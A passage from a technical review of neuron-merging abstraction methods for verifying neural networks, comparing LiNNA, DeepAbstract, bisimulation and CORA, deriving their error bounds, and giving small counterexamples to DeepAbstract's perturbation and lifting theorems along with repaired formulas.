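Linear programming took about a hundred times as long as projection in the greedy version, and the networks it produced were no more accurate. The greedy method with projection gave the most accurate networks except at reduction rates near 90%. Chau and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance method with projection, because it loses little accuracy and takes only seconds.

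The variance method is also fast on larger networks. For seven hidden layers of 100 neurons each, it took 3 seconds on average, compared with 199 for the greedy method. For four hidden layers of 400 neurons each, it took about 2.5 seconds, less than half as long as the bisimulation method.

On the 3×100 MNIST network, LiNNA's abstract networks were more accurate than those of DeepAbstract and the bisimulation method at every reduction rate. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons. Ashok and colleagues had removed only 15.5% of the neurons from a different network of the same shape, but they also used a different stopping rule.

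On Fashion-MNIST, LiNNA's accuracy again stayed stable up to a reduction rate of about 60%, while the bisimulation method's was already falling rapidly at 40%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Chau and colleagues found no such stable range. They suspect this is because plain feed-forward networks are hard to train well on these images.

As with DeepAbstract, wide layers shrink most. In MNIST networks with four hidden layers of at least 400 neurons each, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for the bisimulation method. Chau and colleagues do not define "significant", so these percentages are approximate readings of a curve.

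These results measure accuracy, and Chau and colleagues did not run a verifier on any of the abstract networks. They present LiNNA as a general way to shrink networks that others could combine with a verifier. Verification may also allow much less merging than an accuracy test does. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* reports that DeepAbstract, which clusters neurons by their activations on a dataset, leaves 80–90% of them in place once formal error bounds are required. There is no corresponding figure for LiNNA.

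### Activations compared with weights

Chau and colleagues call similarity between weights syntactic and similarity between activations semantic. In programming, syntax is the written form of a program and semantics is what the program does. A network's weights correspond to the written form, and its activations show what the network does on particular inputs.

Prabhakar's approximate method, δ-bisimulation, is syntactic. It allows two neurons' biases to differ by at most $\delta$, and their total incoming weights from any one group to differ by at most $\delta$.

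With $\delta = 0$, there is a single coarsest grouping, and Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds it. With a positive $\delta$, there may be several. Suppose three neurons have equal biases and one incoming weight each, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If $\delta = 0.2$, the middle neuron can merge with either of the others, but the three cannot all merge, because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by more than $\delta$.

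Prabhakar's paper contains no experiments, so Chau and colleagues had to write their own implementation. They simplified the definition by comparing individual weights instead of group totals. Under Prabhakar's definition, weights of 1 and 3 from a group match weights of 2 and 2 even with $\delta = 0$, but the simplified version matches them only if $\delta$ is at least 1. The full method may therefore do better than the 55% figure.

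LiNNA can also run in a syntactic mode, which fits weighted sums to the neurons' incoming weights instead of their activations. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, this mode was less accurate than bisimulation at low reduction rates and more accurate at high ones. Both methods were generally less accurate than DeepAbstract and LiNNA's normal mode.

*Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2022) shows why weighted sums of weights are unreliable in ReLU networks. It starts with a case that works, in which one neuron's incoming weights and bias are all $r$ times another's, for some positive $r$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(rh) = r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, the first neuron's output is also $r$ times the second's, so a scaled merge is exact on every possible input, not just on a sample set.

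If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are the sums of two other neurons', replacing its output with the sum of their outputs can give the wrong value. The replacement is exact only when the two neurons' weighted sums do not have opposite signs. For example, if those sums are 1 and −1, the removed neuron would have output $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$, but its replacement contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$.

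Ressi and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional MNIST network. In a layer of 128 neurons, they overwrote some neurons' incoming weights with linear combinations of the others', froze the layer, retrained the rest of the network, and then removed the overwritten neurons. When the remaining neurons' weights all had the same sign, accuracy did not change. When the signs were mixed, accuracy could fall, and it fell faster when each combination involved four neurons rather than two.

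Using activations avoids this problem on the sampled inputs. LiNNA records them after the ReLU, so a good fit between activation vectors accounts for the ReLU's effect. On other inputs, different ReLUs may be active and the fit may fail.

Activation-based methods can remove more neurons than weight-based methods, but they rely on later inputs resembling the samples. Weight-based methods can give guarantees even for inputs that were not sampled.

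### How the error grows with depth

Chau and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the outputs of the abstract network $\tilde{D}$ and the original network $D$:

$$\lVert \tilde{D}(\mathbf{x}) - D(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \;\le\; b\,\frac{1 - a^{L-1}}{1 - a}, \qquad a = \lambda(\lVert W \rVert + \eta), \qquad b = \lambda \lVert W \rVert\, \epsilon .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, including the input and output layers. The other symbols each stand for the largest value in any layer:

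- $\epsilon$ is the per-neuron error: the largest difference, on any sample, between a removed neuron's activation and the weighted sum that replaces it.
- $\lVert W \rVert$ measures the size of the original weights. Chau and colleagues write it as a 1-norm, a term with more than one meaning. The proof works if it is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any one neuron.
- $\eta$ measures the size of the weights that LiNNA adds to the basis neurons.
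- $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is the most that the function can multiply the distance between two numbers. For ReLU it is 1.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer. Let $d_\ell$ be the largest error in the activations of the neurons that remain in layer $\ell$. It affects the next layer through the original weights, by up to $\lVert W \rVert d_\ell$, and through the added weights, by up to $\eta\, d_\ell$. The replacements in layer $\ell$ contribute up to $\lVert W \rVert \epsilon$ more. The activation function then multiplies the total by at most $\lambda$, so

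$$d_{\ell+1} \;\le\; a\, d_\ell + b .$$

Both networks receive the same input, so $d_1 = 0$. Applying the inequality $L - 1$ times gives $b(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{L-2})$, which equals the formula in the theorem when $a \neq 1$.

The paper's definition of $\eta$ needs a correction because it adds up the coefficients with their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Suppose LiNNA replaces a neuron by the difference of two basis neurons, with coefficients 1 and −1. Then $\eta = 0$. Now suppose earlier replacements have raised the first basis neuron's activation by 0.1 and lowered the second's by 0.1, so their difference has changed by 0.2. If the next neuron used only the removed neuron, with a weight of 1, its weighted sum also changes by 0.2, but the inequality bounds the change by 0.1. Adding up absolute values instead gives $\eta = 2$, and the inequality holds.

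To see how quickly the bound grows, take $\lambda = 1$, $\lVert W \rVert = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Then $a = 2.5$ and $b = 2\epsilon$. With six layers, the bound is

$$2\epsilon \cdot \frac{2.5^5 - 1}{2.5 - 1} \approx 129\,\epsilon .$$

Keeping the same values and changing only the depth gives:

| Hidden layers | All layers ($L$) | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 51 $\epsilon$ |
| 4 | 6 | 129 $\epsilon$ |
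| 6 | 8 | 812 $\epsilon$ |
| 11 | 13 | about 79,500 $\epsilon$ |

Chau and colleagues' run-time tests included networks with 11 hidden layers. The values in this example are also fairly low. In a layer of 100 neurons, $\lVert W \rVert$ reaches 2 when a neuron's incoming weights average only 0.02 in absolute value. Removing more neurons also tends to raise $\eta$, because the basis neurons take over more weight. If $\eta$ were 1.6 instead of 0.5, the bound for six layers would be about 464 times $\epsilon$.

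The formula is somewhat looser than it needs to be because it includes an error for the first step, even though LiNNA never removes input neurons. Leaving out that error reduces the bound for six layers from $129\epsilon$ to $51\epsilon$, but each extra layer still multiplies the bound by roughly 2.5. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not yet very practical and report measuring far smaller errors, including on images outside the sample set.

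The LiNNA paper presents its bound as an improvement on Prabhakar's, in which the error grows in each layer by a factor of up to $2\lambda$ times the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. For $\lambda = 1$, 100 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1, that factor is 20. LiNNA's factor uses the sum of a neuron's weights, which is usually much smaller than 100 times the largest one. Prabhakar's bound also requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which is hard to calculate.

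For verification, Prabhakar's bound covers more inputs than LiNNA's, although Chau and colleagues also object that it applies to one specific input while theirs covers a set. Prabhakar's bound depends on the input only through the size of its largest entry, so a limit on pixel values gives one bound for every image in an input region. LiNNA's theorem covers only inputs in the sample set, and for those one can run both networks and measure the difference.

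## Error bounds and the transfer of a proof to the original network

LiNNA's theorem covers only sampled inputs. DeepAbstract, published three years earlier, also aimed to prove robustness on all the unsampled images around a sample, and it has three theorems for this purpose. The clustering theorem bounds the error that merging causes on the sampled inputs. The perturbation theorem extends this bound to slightly changed inputs. The lifting theorem turns bounds on the abstract network's neurons into bounds for the original network, so that a proof about the abstract network carries over to the original.

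The clustering theorem is correct under the right reading of its notation. The perturbation and lifting theorems are false as stated, and networks with one input and two hidden neurons are enough to show it. Ashok and colleagues describe lifting as a proof of concept and warn that the perturbation bound may be too coarse to give useful guarantees. In the examples below, however, the bounds are too narrow.

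### Error on the sampled inputs

The sample radius of neuron $i$ is the Euclidean distance between its activation vector and that of its representative $r$:

$$\epsilon_i = \lVert \mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{a}_r \rVert .$$

Let $\mathbf{err}^{(\ell)} = \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^{(\ell)} - \mathbf{z}^{(\ell)}$ be the change that merging causes in the activations of layer $\ell$. A removed neuron has no activation of its own in the abstract network, so its entry in $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^{(\ell)}$ is its representative's activation. The clustering theorem states that, for every input in the sample set,

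$$|\mathbf{err}^{(\ell+1)}| \;\le\; |W^{(\ell)}\, \mathbf{err}^{(\ell)}| + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{(\ell+1)},$$

where the inequality applies to each neuron separately.

The proof bounds the error in layer $\ell+1$ in two steps. Suppose that all layers up to $\ell$ have been merged and layer $\ell+1$ has not. Adding a removed neuron's outgoing weights to its representative's has the same effect as keeping the neuron and giving it the representative's activation, so the weighted sums in layer $\ell+1$ shift by exactly $W^{(\ell)}\mathbf{err}^{(\ell)}$. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so each activation shifts by no more than its weighted sum does. Merging layer $\ell+1$ then replaces neuron $i$'s activation with its representative's. On any one sample, these two activations differ by at most $\epsilon_i$, the length of the vector of their differences over all samples.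 Adding the bounds on the two shifts gives the theorem.

In the earlier three-neuron example, neurons a and b had a sample radius of about 0.14, and b had an outgoing weight of 1. The theorem therefore bounds the shift in the next neuron's weighted sum at about 0.14, and the largest actual shift was 0.1.

The published proof is slightly different, and one of its lines is wrong. It bounds the shift in the activations by $|\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(\ell)}\mathbf{err}^{(\ell)})|$. If a neuron's weighted sum falls from 1 to 0, the shift in the sum is −1, so this bound is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, but the activation has fallen by 1. The final inequality still holds because it uses the size of the shift in the sum, without the ReLU.

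The signs of the errors need care too. The main text defines $\mathbf{err}$ with its sign, while the appendix uses its absolute value, and the theorem holds only with the sign. With absolute errors, positive and negative weights could cancel each other, as the signed coefficients do in LiNNA's definition of $\eta$. The theorem itself only delivers the size of each error, so anyone who applies it over several layers has to assume the worst combination of signs:

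$$\mathbf{e}^{(\ell+1)} = |W^{(\ell)}|\, \mathbf{e}^{(\ell)} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{(\ell+1)}, \qquad \mathbf{e}^{(1)} = 0 .$$

Here $\mathbf{e}^{(\ell)}$ is an upper bound on the size of the errors in layer $\ell$. This recursion holds for every sampled input and any number of layers, provided the radii are computed from the partly merged network's activations. DeepAbstract's algorithm records those activations, but the definition given with the theorem uses the original network's activations.

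The Euclidean norm makes the bound larger than necessary. If two neurons differ by 0.1 on every sample, their sample radius is 0.1 times the square root of the number of samples, which is 1 for 100 samples and 10 for 10,000. The proof requires only the largest single difference, which LiNNA's theorem uses. With the Euclidean norm, collecting more data can only loosen the bound, even when the neurons agree as well on the new samples as on the old ones.

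One might hope that an oversized radius at least leaves a safety margin for unsampled inputs. It does not. Take two neurons with two inputs,

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 20x_2 + 0.1),$$

and 100 samples in which $x_1$ varies between 0 and 1 while $x_2$ is always 0, like a corner pixel that is black in every image. The neurons differ by 0.1 on every sample, so the radius is 1, ten times the largest difference. If $x_2$ now rises to 0.1, the difference becomes 2.1, more than twice the radius.

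### Adding a perturbation

The perturbation theorem concerns a sample $\mathbf{x}$ and a nearby input $\mathbf{x}'$ that differs from it by at most $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. With the layers numbered as before, it states that

$$|\tilde{D}(\mathbf{x}') - D(\mathbf{x})| \;\le\; |\tilde{W}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{W}^{(1)} \boldsymbol{\delta}| + |\mathbf{err}^{(L)}| .$$

(The paper's version has one matrix too many, but this is only a numbering slip.) The proof uses the abstract network's output on the sample, $\tilde{D}(\mathbf{x})$, as an intermediate point. The distance from $\tilde{D}(\mathbf{x})$ to $D(\mathbf{x})$ is the clustering error. For the distance from $\tilde{D}(\mathbf{x}')$ to $\tilde{D}(\mathbf{x})$, the proof multiplies the perturbation by each weight matrix in turn and omits the ReLUs, on the ground that $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \le h$.

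That inequality is false for negative numbers, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. A network that computes the absolute value of its input shows the damage:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose the sample is $x = 0$, the tolerance is 1, and no neurons are merged, so the clustering error is zero. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1, so the matrix product is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 0$. According to the theorem, the output cannot change. But when $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, because the first neuron rises to 1 and the second stays at 0. The product is calculated as if the second neuron had fallen to −1 and cancelled the first neuron's rise.

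The theorem can fail even without a ReLU, because a perturbation can raise one input while lowering another. For a network that computes $x_1 - x_2$, with a tolerance of 1 on each input, the product of the weights and tolerances is $1 - 1 = 0$, but raising $x_1$ by 1 and lowering $x_2$ by 1 changes the output by 2.

Absolute values repair the inequality:

$$|\tilde{D}(\mathbf{x}') - D(\mathbf{x})| \;\le\; |\tilde{W}^{(L-1)}| \cdots |\tilde{W}^{(1)}|\, \boldsymbol{\delta} + |\mathbf{err}^{(L)}| .$$

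In each layer, the weighted sums can change by at most the absolute weights times the changes in the previous layer, and ReLU does not enlarge these changes. The new bound is 2 in both examples, while the true maximum change is 1 for the absolute value and 2 for the subtraction.

Even the repaired inequality does not justify the robustness test that Ashok and colleagues build on it. They compute the abstract network's scores on the sample and subtract the total error from one label's score. They certify the label if the result exceeds every other score plus its error. To certify the original network, the error would have to cover that network's output on the perturbed input, $D(\mathbf{x}')$. But $D(\mathbf{x}')$ does not appear in the theorem, where only the abstract network is applied to the perturbed input.

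Putting the original weight matrices into the product closes this gap, but then the abstract network is unnecessary. Running the original network once on the sample gives $D(\mathbf{x})$ exactly, and the same product bounds how much a perturbation can change this value, with no clustering error to add.

### How lifting is meant to work

The lifting theorem is the more ambitious attempt. DeepPoly computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron of the abstract network, and these bounds may prove the abstract network robust. Lifting widens the bounds to allow for the merged neurons. Let $\tilde{W}_+$ contain the positive entries of $\tilde{W}$ and $\tilde{W}_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The widened bounds for the next layer are

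$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}^{(\ell+1)} = \max\!\big(0,\; \tilde{W}_+^{(\ell)}(\hat{\mathbf{u}}^{(\ell)} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{(\ell)}) + \tilde{W}_-^{(\ell)}(\hat{\mathbf{l}}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{(\ell)}) + \tilde{\mathbf{b}}^{(\ell+1)}\big),$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{l}}^{(\ell+1)} = \max\!\big(0,\; \tilde{W}_+^{(\ell)}(\hat{\mathbf{l}}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{(\ell)}) + \tilde{W}_-^{(\ell)}(\hat{\mathbf{u}}^{(\ell)} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{(\ell)}) + \tilde{\mathbf{b}}^{(\ell+1)}\big).$$

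The calculation starts from $\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$. For the upper bound, positive weights multiply the highest values the previous layer might take, and negative weights multiply the lowest. The output layer omits the maximum with zero. The radius $\epsilon$ of a representative has to mean the largest sample radius in its group, although the paper's formula, taken literally, makes it zero.

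The appendix to DeepAbstract contains a small example with two output scores. On the abstract network, DeepPoly computes bounds of 5 to 13 for the first score and 0 to 4 for the second, so the first is always higher. Lifting lowers the first score's minimum to $5 - 2\epsilon$ and raises the second's maximum to $4 + \epsilon$. The proof transfers to the original network if $5 - 2\epsilon > 4 + \epsilon$, which holds when the radius $\epsilon$ is below one third. Ashok and colleagues chose the merged neurons by hand for this example and give no value for $\epsilon$.

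That example adds margins to the bounds DeepPoly returned. The theorem's formula instead takes only the input region from DeepPoly and recomputes everything after it by interval arithmetic. If nothing is merged, all radii are zero and the formula gives plain intervals. For the sum $a + b$ in the background section, it would return a maximum of 4, where DeepPoly finds 3. A proof that depends on DeepPoly's extra precision can therefore fail to transfer even when the two networks are identical.

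The theorem also states that the widened range contains the range DeepPoly computes for the original network. This can also fail without any merging, but the failure is harmless. If a ReLU's input runs from −1 to 2, the rule of Singh and colleagues gives −1 as the lower bound of its output, while the lifting formula gives 0. The output is never negative, so 0 is the better bound. A sound proof has to cover the values that the original neurons can take, but it need not reproduce another tool's bounds on them.

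The published proof is an induction over the layers. It assumes that the widened bounds are wide enough in one layer and compares the two sides of the inequality for the next, group by group. For a group $C$ with representative $r$ and a neuron $n$ in the next layer, the part of the argument with positive weights is

$$\tilde{w}^{+}_{n,r}(\hat{u}_r + \epsilon_r) - \sum_{m \in C} w^{+}_{n,m} u_m \;=\; \sum_{m \in C} w^{+}_{n,m}\,(\hat{u}_r + \epsilon_r - u_m) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

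The equality assumes that the positive part of the merged weight is the sum of the positive parts of the old weights. The last step assumes that $\hat{u}_r + \epsilon_r \ge u_m$ for every neuron in the group, which the appendix justifies "by definition of" the radius. Each assumption fails on a small network.

### Neurons that agree on the samples but not in the region

Take one input $x$, the samples 0 and 1, and the network

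$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 3), \qquad y = 2 - p - q .$$

Both neurons output zero on both samples, so their activation vectors are identical and the sample radius is 0. Merging q into p gives p an outgoing weight of −2, and the abstract network computes $\tilde{y} = 2 - 2p$.

| Input | p | q | Original output y | Abstract output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sample) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
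| 1 (sample) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The region to verify is now 0.5 to 1.5, which is the sample 1 with a tolerance of 0.5. On this region p lies between 0 and 0.5. The lifting formula adds a radius of 0 and returns a lower bound of $2 - 2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$, certifying that the original output is at least 1 throughout the region. But the original output is 0 at $x = 1.5$.

This becomes a robustness query if we add a second output that is always 0.5 and let the higher score decide the label. Lifting certifies that the label is the same across the region, but in the original network the label changes at $x = 1.375$, where y drops below 0.5. The perturbation theorem also wrongly certifies the label, even with absolute values. Its total error for y is $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$, so its lower bound on y is $2 - 1 = 1$, which is above 0.5. With the original weights, the error would be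 $(1 + 3) \cdot 0.5 = 2$, and the theorem would correctly not certify the label.

The proof fails at the step that the appendix justifies by definition. That step requires $\hat{u}_p + \epsilon \ge u_q$, but here the left side is $0.5 + 0$ and the right side is 1.5. The inequality fails because the sample radius $\epsilon$ compares the two neurons only at 0 and 1, while the upper bound $u_q$ covers every input up to 1.5. The step needs the region radius, which is an upper bound on the difference between the neurons over the whole region. Here the difference is $2(x-1)$ once $x$ passes 1, so the smallest valid region radius is 1.

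Whether the lifted bound is safe depends on which neuron is kept as the representative. If q were kept, the abstract network would compute $2 - 2q$, and lifting would return a lower bound of −1, which is safe. But the neurons have identical activation vectors on the samples, so k-means cannot distinguish between them.

Adding 1.5 to the sample set raises the sample radius to 1, which in this case is the correct region radius. But the same problem exists for any finite set of samples. With samples at 0, 1 and 1.5, for example, the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 4.5)$ both output zero on every sample but differ for all $x > 1.5$.

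### Opposite outgoing weights

Suppose someone has supplied the correct region radius. The lifting formula can still fail if the merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign. Keep the same p, q and region, and change the output to

$$y = 2 + p - q .$$

The merged weight is now $1 + (-1) = 0$, so the abstract network outputs 2 for every input. The lifting formula multiplies the radius by the merged weight, so it certifies that the original output is exactly 2, whatever the radius. But at $x = 1.5$ the original output is $2 + 0.5 - 1.5 = 1$.

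This time the error in the published proof is an equality that does not always hold. The positive part of the merged weight is 0, while the positive parts of the two old weights add up to 1. The two quantities are equal only when the group does not contain both positive and negative weights. DeepAbstract does not prevent such mixed groups, because it runs k-means on activations without considering outgoing weights. Two neurons may well have weights of the same sign towards one neuron in the next layer and opposite signs towards another.

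The most direct correction is to sum each group's positive and negative outgoing weights separately. With a region radius of 1, the lower bound then becomes $2 + 1 \cdot (0 - 1) - 1 \cdot (0.5 + 1) = -0.5$, which is valid but well below the true minimum of 1.

### A lifting formula that holds

A better correction follows from writing out what merging does to a weighted sum. Let $r(m)$ be the representative of neuron $m$. In the original network, neuron $n$ of the next layer receives

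$$h_n(\mathbf{x}) = b_n + \sum_{r} \tilde{w}_{n,r}\, z_r(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_{m\ \text{removed}} w_{n,m}\big(z_m(\mathbf{x}) - z_{r(m)}(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

The first sum runs over the neurons that remain, with their merged weights. The second adds back the difference between each removed neuron and its representative. The equation is exact for every input, sampled or not.

Let $\rho_m$ be the region radius of neuron $m$, so that $|z_m(\mathbf{x}) - z_{r(m)}(\mathbf{x})| \le \rho_m$ for every $\mathbf{x}$ in the input region, measured in the original network. The second sum can then never exceed

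$$\mu_n = \sum_{m\ \text{removed}} |w_{n,m}|\, \rho_m$$

in either direction. If $\hat{l}_r$ and $\hat{u}_r$ bound the original activations of the remaining neurons, the weighted sum satisfies

$$\sum_r \big(\tilde{w}^{+}_{n,r}\, \hat{l}_r + \tilde{w}^{-}_{n,r}\, \hat{u}_r\big) + b_n - \mu_n \;\le\; h_n(\mathbf{x}) \;\le\; \sum_r \big(\tilde{w}^{+}_{n,r}\, \hat{u}_r + \tilde{w}^{-}_{n,r}\, \hat{l}_r\big) + b_n + \mu_n .$$

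Applying ReLU to both ends gives the bounds for neuron $n$, and the calculation then repeats for the next layer. The bounds are correct for the input layer by definition, and each step keeps them correct, so they are correct for the output.

For the two networks above, $\rho_q = 1$ and q's outgoing weight has size 1, so the margin $\mu$ is 1. These are the lower bounds that each version gives for y on the region from 0.5 to 1.5:

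| Method | $y = 2 - p - q$ | $y = 2 + p - q$ |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Published formula, sample radius 0 | 1 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| Published formula, region radius 1 | −1 | 2 (wrong) |
| Separate totals by sign, region radius 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Repaired formula, region radius 1 | 0 | 1 |

The repaired formula gives both minima exactly, but this is partly luck, since its upper bound is 3 in both cases and the true maximum is 2. When the signs agree, the repaired formula is also tighter than the published one with the same radius. The published formula multiplies the radius by the whole merged weight, including the representative's original weight. The representative's own activation needs no correction, so only the removed neurons should contribute to the error term.

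The margins still add up quickly in a wide layer. If merging removes 50 neurons, each with a region radius of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 0.05, the bounds of a neuron in the next layer move outwards by $50 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.1 = 0.25$ on each side. Later layers multiply this widening by their own weights.

The same equation works for LiNNA if, over the whole region, $\rho_m$ bounds the difference between a removed neuron and the weighted sum that replaces it.

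We can also treat the margin as an unknown addition to the neuron's bias, between $-\mu_n$ and $\mu_n$, and run DeepPoly on the abstract network with these uncertain biases, so the repair doesn't require interval arithmetic. DeepPoly can then cancel terms as usual, and if no neurons are merged, it returns its ordinary bounds. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* also adds the merging error to the next layer's biases, and gets the necessary bounds by computing a range for each neuron over the input region.

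Every version of the formula needs a region radius. Activations on samples can show that a proposed radius is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, if two neurons differ by 0.3 on a sample in the region, a region radius of 0.2 is too small.

### Merging rules that are safe by construction

Some methods don't need the radius. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) refines the approach of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, which merges only neurons that move the output in the same direction. Its preparation step at most doubles the size of the network, while the older one could quadruple it. When the method merges two neurons that increase the output, the new neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the larger bias, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the old ones. With non-negative inputs, the new neuron is at least as active as either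 neuron it replaces.

An upper bound on $-y$ gives a lower bound on $y$. In the first of the two small networks, $-y = -2 + p + q$, so both neurons increase $-y$ and may be merged. The larger incoming weight is 3 and the larger bias is −1, so the merged neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 1)$ with an outgoing weight of 2. At $x = 1.5$ the abstract output is $-2 + 2 \cdot 3.5 = 5$, which proves that $y$ is at least −5. The true minimum is 0, so the bound is sound but very loose. In the second network, $-y = -2 - p + q$. Here $p$ decreases $-y$ and $q$ increases it, so the rule forbids the merge that made the lifting formula fail.

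In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) replace each weight of the merged network with a set of possible weights. Their abstract network is sound if, for every input, some choice from these sets reproduces the original output. They show that a merging rule can be sound for one activation function and unsound for another.

Their example uses the neurons from the absolute-value network, with weights of 1 and −1 on a single input. One output copies the first neuron, another copies the second, and a third adds them. Merging the two neurons and letting each weight range over an interval is sound with ReLU, but not with a leaky version that halves negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. At $x = 1$ the leaky neurons output 1 and −0.5, so the first two outputs have opposite signs. The merged network has a single hidden neuron with non-negative outgoing weights, so its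 outputs can never have opposite signs and no choice of weights reproduces the original.

### The published record

No erratum to DeepAbstract seems to have appeared, and later papers treat its guarantees as valid. Ashok and colleagues published it at a peer-reviewed conference, and it has 37 citations in Scopus. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* counts it among the few reduction methods with formal error bounds and criticizes only how little of a network it removes. Liu and colleagues call it incomplete because it depends on a particular verifier and cannot refine the abstract network after a spurious counterexample. Neither paper questions its soundness. The counterexamples above are short enough for readers to check and do not depend on rounding or on details of the program.

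Chau and colleagues are more cautious in the LiNNA paper, which shares two authors with DeepAbstract. They write that comparing activations makes the error harder to analyse than comparing weights does. In their experiments, the error on unseen data never exceeded the error on the data used for merging, and was usually much smaller. They suggest that measured errors could therefore allow a tighter transfer of results to the original network. Such measurements are useful evidence about typical inputs, but they leave the same gap in a proof as the sample radius does, because they too cover only finitely many points.

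A more recent approach would catch mistakes like these automatically. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* splits a verification result into two proofs, one that the abstract network has the required property and one that the abstraction is sound. In its example, the second proof shows that, for every input in the region, the original network's output lies within the abstract network's set of possible outputs. For $y = 2 - p - q$, DeepAbstract's proof about the abstract network is correct, since $2 - 2p$ is at least 1. But the soundness proof could not be completed, because at $x = 1.5$ the original network outputs 0, which is outside the abstract network's set of possible outputs.

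The error also affects the experiments. Ashok and colleagues report how many images they certified by lifting, but these results are not proofs insofar as they rely on the published formula. The labels may well still be robust. Confirming this would require repeating the lifting step with region radii or verifying the original network directly.

Two uses of the merged network don't require lifting a proof to the original network. The first, which Ashok and colleagues also propose, is to deploy the merged network in place of the original. A sound verifier's proof then applies to the network that is actually running, regardless of how closely the original neurons resembled their representatives. The second is to search for counterexamples, since we can check whether a candidate is real by running the original network on it once.

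## Merging with bounds that hold for every input in the region

Lifting needs a region radius that samples cannot provide, so other methods base their guarantee on the network's weights and the input region. These methods can still use samples to choose which neurons to merge, because a poor choice makes the abstract network less precise but never unsound.

### Replacing neurons with intervals

CORA is a MATLAB toolbox that computes the set of all values a system can reach. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff developed a neuron-merging method for it, which they describe in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. The method computes an interval $[l_i, u_i]$ that contains every value neuron $i$ can take over the input region. It then collects neurons with similar intervals in merge buckets. A bucket has a centre $c$ and a tolerance $\tau$, and it may contain neuron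 $i$ only if the neuron's whole interval fits:

$$[l_i, u_i] \subseteq [c - \tau,\ c + \tau].$$

CORA deletes all the neurons in the buckets and adds their possible contributions to the biases of the next layer. If $B$ is the set of deleted neurons, the bias of neuron $n$ in the next layer becomes an interval:

$$\hat b_n = b_n + \sum_{m \in B} w_{n,m}\,[l_m, u_m].$$

The networks that broke the lifting theorem show how this works. On the region from 0.5 to 1.5, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ lies in $[0, 1.5]$. Both fit a bucket with centre 0.75 and tolerance 0.75. For $y = 2 - p - q$, deleting them gives

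$$y \in 2 - [0, 0.5] - [0, 1.5] = [0, 2],$$

which is exactly the true range. DeepAbstract's lifting formula had certified a minimum of 1.

The buckets can be static or dynamic. Static buckets sit at the values where an activation function levels off, which are 0 and 1 for the sigmoid and 0 for ReLU. Dynamic buckets are centred on the midpoints of the neurons' intervals. Ladner and Althoff note that a clustering algorithm like DeepAbstract's could also form the buckets, but they use midpoints because the extra computation then grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

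CORA needs the intervals before it can decide what to delete, but its usual way of bounding a layer is expensive. It represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a coefficient move together, so a zonotope preserves relations that separate intervals lose. To avoid building a zonotope for a full-sized layer, CORA looks one layer ahead with interval arithmetic:

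1. Enclose the current layer's zonotope in one interval per neuron.
2. Push these intervals through the next layer's weights and activation function.
3. Choose the buckets, delete their neurons and adjust the biases of the layer after that.
4. Push the zonotope through the reduced layer, and repeat.

The intervals from step 2 can be wider than necessary because step 1 discards the relations between neurons. Each round starts again from a zonotope, so the extra width does not build up as it does in ordinary interval propagation.

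### Why the original output stays inside the bounds

The soundness proof splits each weighted sum into kept and deleted neurons. Let $K$ be the set of kept neurons in a layer. For any input $\mathbf{x}$ in the region, neuron $n$ of the next layer of the original network receives

$$h_n(\mathbf{x}) = b_n + \sum_{m \in K} w_{n,m}\, z_m(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_{m \in B} w_{n,m}\, z_m(\mathbf{x}).$$

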